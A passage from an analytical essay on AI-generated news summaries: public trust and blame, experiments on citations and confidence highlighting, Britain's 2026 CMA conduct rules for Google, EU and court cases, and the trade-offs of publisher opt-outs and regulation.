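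This comparison slightly overstates how well newspapers' errors get corrected. Many people who read a false story never see the correction, and libel law protects reputations rather than accuracy, so it doesn't cover a wrong figure for building permits. An AI company can also change every later answer at once, which a newspaper can't do. Apple suspended its news summaries after the BBC complained, and Bing stopped showing summaries for the searches that NPR had reported to Microsoft. But large news organizations found those errors and had the companies' attention, advantages that a tenants' union lacks.

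### Whom people trust and blame

Status-Q's *Fake (AI) News* quotes 2025 BBC research which found that 42% of British adults would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its work contained errors. They held both the AI provider and the news brand responsible. Just over a third completely trusted AI to summarize information accurately, including almost half of those under 35.

For *Generative AI and Audiences*, Ipsos surveyed 2,000 British adults in April and May 2025 about AI in the media. It found that 63% looked to the government and independent regulators to govern this use of AI, but people still held media brands directly responsible.

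A news brand can also make an AI answer more believable. *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (Reeves, 2026) describes an Ipsos survey of 1,000 people in Britain for AOP, a trade body for online publishers. Trust in an answer was above 90% when people completely trusted the source it cited, about 25% when they neither trusted nor distrusted it, and about 10% when they completely distrusted it. AOP has an interest in showing that its members' names are valuable, and the correlation doesn't prove that the citation caused the trust. Still, these surveys suggest that a newspaper's reputation can make people trust a summary the newspaper didn't write, and that the newspaper can then share the blame for the summary's mistakes.

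### Links raise trust even when they are wrong

*The Rise of AI Search* proposes linking each nontrivial claim to the specific passage that supports it, which would make errors easier to find. Someone who clicked on "Building permits fell 12% after the city capped rents" would see that the researchers had written "may." The links would not reveal that the summary left out the builders' cooperative, because an omitted claim has no link.

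Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, tested whether people's trust depends on the links being valid. A representative sample of 4,927 U.S. adults read text from Google's AI Overviews answering nine questions, such as whether gun control reduces crime and whether immigration takes or creates jobs. Some participants saw the text without references, while others saw it with references that were randomly either valid or faulty, for instance broken or invented. Participants rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was.

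References increased people's trust in the answers and their willingness to share them. Faulty references had the same effect as valid ones. The increase was larger among people without a college degree and among those who had never worked in technology.

The researchers varied the links but not the accuracy of the text, so the experiment doesn't show that links make people believe false statements. The effect was statistically significant for police oversight, inflation and jobs lost to AI, but not for gun control, immigration, taxes, health care, vaccines or climate change. People may already have firm opinions on some of those topics, though effects are also harder to detect one topic at a time.

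References led people to click more and spend more time on the results. In Melumad and Yun's research, however, adding links to ChatGPT's answers did not deepen learning. Links to exact passages would probably help casual readers less than people with a reason to check, such as the union's staff or a journalist. The links would also let an auditor compare thousands of claims with their sources, which could eventually benefit casual readers too.

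### Marking doubt and disagreement

*The Rise of AI Search* also recommends highlighting how confident the model is in each statement and adding a badge to claims on which reputable sources disagree. Li and Aral tested the highlighting. Some participants saw only low-confidence text marked in orange, while others also saw high-confidence text marked in green. Both versions lowered trust, but the one with green marks lowered it less.

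Good highlighting would make people doubt the weak statements in an answer and still trust the strong ones. Participants rated each answer as a whole, so the experiment can't show whether highlighting did this. *The Rise of AI Search* cites more encouraging research on consumer choices, in which highlighting made people rely less on wrong answers without slowing them down. A company may still hesitate to add a feature that makes people trust its product less.

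A badge for contested claims would show that people dispute a claim, which is separate from the model's confidence. A model can assign high confidence to the statement that landlords blame the cap for the fall in permits, even though other people dispute that the cap is to blame. The badge belongs on the claim about the cause. Putting one on every statement that anybody rejects would create false balance. The methods for sorting viewpoints before writing could help the software find disagreements, but they can't determine which ones deserve a badge.

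### Labels and independent monitoring

IPPR wants standard "nutrition labels" that show people where an AI answer comes from and what shaped it. A policy brief from the European think tank interface proposes something similar. The closest evidence comes from Li and Aral, who showed participants Google's own explanation of how its AI answers work. The explanation had no effect on trust on average, but it raised trust among people who had never used generative AI. A general explanation may reassure people without helping them judge the answer in front of them. A more specific label, such as "Five of these eight pages repeat a landlords' press release," would at least give them a reason to be careful.

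Outside monitoring doesn't depend on readers noticing errors. EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) calls for ongoing independent checks and for regulators to enforce existing laws on digital services and media pluralism. The broadcasters also published a toolkit for AI developers with a checklist for good answers and a list of error types to track. The BBC wants AI companies to disclose the scale of their errors, according to Research Live's *BBC research finds ‘significant issues’ over accuracy of AI responses*.

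*The Rise of AI Search* suggests that governments fund academic and civil society groups to measure AI answers regularly, much as statisticians track inflation by pricing the same basket of goods. Asking the same questions every quarter would reveal changes such as the sudden appearance of Overviews on Covid. But companies could tune their systems to a published list, and the questions would become outdated as the news changed. The groups would need to keep some questions secret and keep replacing others. They would also have to ask each question several times, because one answer might not be typical.

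The corrections by Apple and Microsoft are evidence that outside checks can work, at least for conspicuous errors. It is less clear whether such checks can also correct a tendency, such as regularly dropping the word "may." The BBC found fewer significant problems in its second round of tests than in its first, but the companies had released new models in the meantime, which could explain the improvement.

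### Britain's rules for Google

In October 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's competition regulator, gave Google "strategic market status" in search. This status lets the CMA impose rules on Google without finding that it broke the law. The CMA imposed the first such rules on June 3, 2026.

The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) obliges Google to let publishers keep their pages out of its AI answers and the training of its AI models. Google may not lower their position in ordinary results for doing so. It must also tell publishers how often people see and click their content in AI features, and take reasonable steps to credit sources clearly and accurately. The rules apply to answers that people in Britain see, wherever the publisher is based.

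The CMA turned down several requests that would have made errors easier to find or correct:

| What publishers and others asked for | What the CMA decided |
|---|---|
| A way to withdraw single pages | Google must provide one |
| Control over fine-tuning, a later stage of training | Google must provide it, but need not remove material already in a model |
| Separate controls for AI Overviews and AI Mode | Not required, because they would add complexity |
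| A ban on using withdrawn pages found in open datasets | Not required |
| Published figures on factual accuracy, which the CMA had itself proposed | Dropped, but Google must explain how it measures accuracy |
| A formal complaints process for wrong attributions | Not required, because it could be too onerous for an index of billions of websites |
| Payment for content | Not included, though the CMA may take further action |

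*The publisher conduct requirement* (CMA, 2026) gives Google until December 3, 2026, to comply with most of the rules and another three months to provide the control for single pages. Google must also explain how publishers can flag a wrong or missing attribution. In the first year, it must submit and publish a compliance report every six months, the CMA said when it imposed the rules.

These rights belong to publishers, which the CMA defines as anyone who puts content on the web. The tenants' union qualifies if it has a website. It can withdraw its own pages, but it can't make Google correct a false sentence about the union that came from the landlords' website. Withdrawing might make matters worse, because the summarizer could no longer use the union's own account of its position.

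### Google's case

Google told the CMA that it already has every incentive to fix recurring errors, since people want accurate answers and publishers can now leave. It also said the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons on Overviews bring in a lot of useful feedback. But the buttons are less useful for the errors that matter most in a dispute, because people can't report a mistake they haven't noticed. A landlord might also press thumbs-down on an accurate sentence because it favors tenants.

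Google's objection to publishing accuracy figures is stronger. If only Google had to publish them, people would have nothing to compare them with, and competitors could exploit the figures without revealing their own. The CMA agreed, adding that it had seen no evidence that Google was less accurate than comparable services. Google's objection is a good reason to require the same figures from all large AI companies, but the CMA's rules apply only to Google.

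Google argued that having to credit every source that made a "significant contribution" could force it to display dozens of irrelevant or unreliable links. Google said this could make search worse and send publishers fewer clicks. The CMA removed the phrase and let Google decide how to design the links.

The two sides disagreed more about the quality of clicks. Google's head of search has argued that Overviews mainly replace visits from people who would have left quickly. Google told the CMA that most publishers can already judge the quality of their visits with Google's Search Console tool and their own software. The CMA found this information insufficient and required Google to mark visits that come from AI features, which will let publishers see whether those visitors stay longer or subscribe more often. But the marks won't show whether the people who never clicked would have left quickly.

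### The European inquiry and the courts

In December 2025 the European Commission opened a broader investigation into whether Google imposes unfair terms on publishers and YouTube creators, or gives itself access to their content that rival AI developers can't get (European Commission, *Commission opens investigation into possible anticompetitive conduct by Google*). Such investigations have no legal deadline (European Interest, *Commission investigates Google for possible anticompetitive conduct in online content use*).

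The investigation was still open in September 2026. The Express Tribune's *EU antitrust regulators quiz publishers on Google's AI search opt-out* (2026) reports that the Commission had asked publishers whether they would use Google's new control and what would influence that decision. Their answers could determine the outcome. *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the EU separately fined Google €460 million in July 2026 over its treatment of services in search results, but that decision did not cover AI Overviews.

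Courts have dealt with false summaries and unlicensed ones under different laws. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit, and it falsely said the suit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. Walters sued for defamation. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because the journalist had not believed the answer, OpenAI had warned users about errors, and Walters had shown no damages. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and a case could end differently if many people believed a false summary and its subject lost work.

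Copyright law protects an article's wording but not its facts, so a summary that restates the facts in new words is hard to challenge. In *Advance Local Media v. Cohere*, publishers argued that an AI company's summaries copied their expression, not only their facts. In November 2025 a federal judge in New York allowed that claim to proceed, without finding that the company broke the law. The BBC also threatened legal action against Perplexity in 2025 for using its content without permission, as IPPR notes. These copyright claims would not help a tenants' union that a summary had misrepresented.

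### Whether opting out protects reporting

Supporters of the new controls expect them to strengthen publishers' position in negotiations. If Google needs a newspaper's reporting and the newspaper can refuse, Google has a reason to pay. Many British publishers have already blocked Google's AI features, according to MediaCat UK's *Google AI Overviews slash clicks by 40%*.

The objection to letting sources withdraw is that the most careful ones may be the ones that leave. IPPR argues that the BBC's absence from ChatGPT harms the public, because the country's most trusted news outlet is missing from its most widely used AI tool. In the rent-cap case, if the newspaper withdrew, the summarizer could be left with the landlords' press release and no mention of who paid for the study.

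A single newspaper may also gain little by withdrawing. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, Overviews reduced clicks to outside websites by about 25 for every 100 searches that triggered one. If one newspaper withdraws and Google writes the Overview from other pages, the newspaper doesn't regain those clicks. It also loses little, because links inside the Overviews produced only about three clicks per 100 searches, shared among all the cited pages. Publishers would gain more only if so many withdrew that Google stopped showing the Overview.

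This arithmetic makes opting out more useful to publishers acting together than to one acting alone. It also supports IPPR's proposal for collective licensing, in which AI companies would pay a wide range of publishers under shared agreements, giving good sources a reason to stay. The British rules don't provide for this. According to MediaCat UK, Tim Cowen, a competition lawyer and cofounder of the Movement for an Open Web, complained that they give publishers no way to earn money from AI use and that the value of publishers' content is hard to determine.

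As a partial compromise, a newspaper could use the control for single pages to withhold its investigations and leave its routine reports available. But the story it most wants to protect, such as the one revealing the study's funder, may be the one that would most improve the summary. Opting out can protect the business that pays for reporting, but until it leads to a deal, people who rely on summaries are likely to be worse informed.

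### Whether rules would give the state the same power

The case for regulating how AI systems summarize disputes is that companies already decide this without public scrutiny. IPPR's *AI's got news for you* calls their decisions "invisible editorial choices." Google began answering Covid questions on a large scale without announcing it, and people had no way to object or even to learn of the change. People could at least challenge a public rule in court and at elections.

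But the Covid case can also support the opposite view. If American politics caused the change, as *The Rise of AI Search* infers from weak evidence, then Google altered its answers to suit the government even though no law required it to. A government with formal authority to define a fair summary would have even more influence. UK Parliament's *Fracturing news environment risks a grim future for UK* reports a related warning from a House of Lords committee that well-meaning government intervention in the news can undermine the media's independence.

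A regulator can check whether Google credits its sources or honors a publisher's withdrawal without deciding who is right about rent caps. But a rule requiring "balanced" answers would force an official to decide whether an answer should mention the small builders and how much weight it should give each study.

Some proposals in *The Rise of AI Search* fall between these two kinds of rule. One would require a minimum number of diverse links on subjects such as public health and civic information, and allow a fast appeal when a system regularly overlooks authoritative sources. Someone would have to decide which sources are authoritative. On the rent cap, the city government would probably qualify, although it passed the cap and has an interest in defending it.

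IPPR also proposes public funding for an AI news service led by the BBC. This would give people an alternative without controlling what other companies' summaries contain. Because the service would depend on public money, it would need protection from ministers who disliked its answers.

Disclosure rules carry less risk, though a government could still use them to investigate only companies it disliked. A public archive of AI answers about the rent cap would let landlords, tenants and small builders find errors and argue over them from the same evidence, and the archive's keeper would not have to decide who was right.
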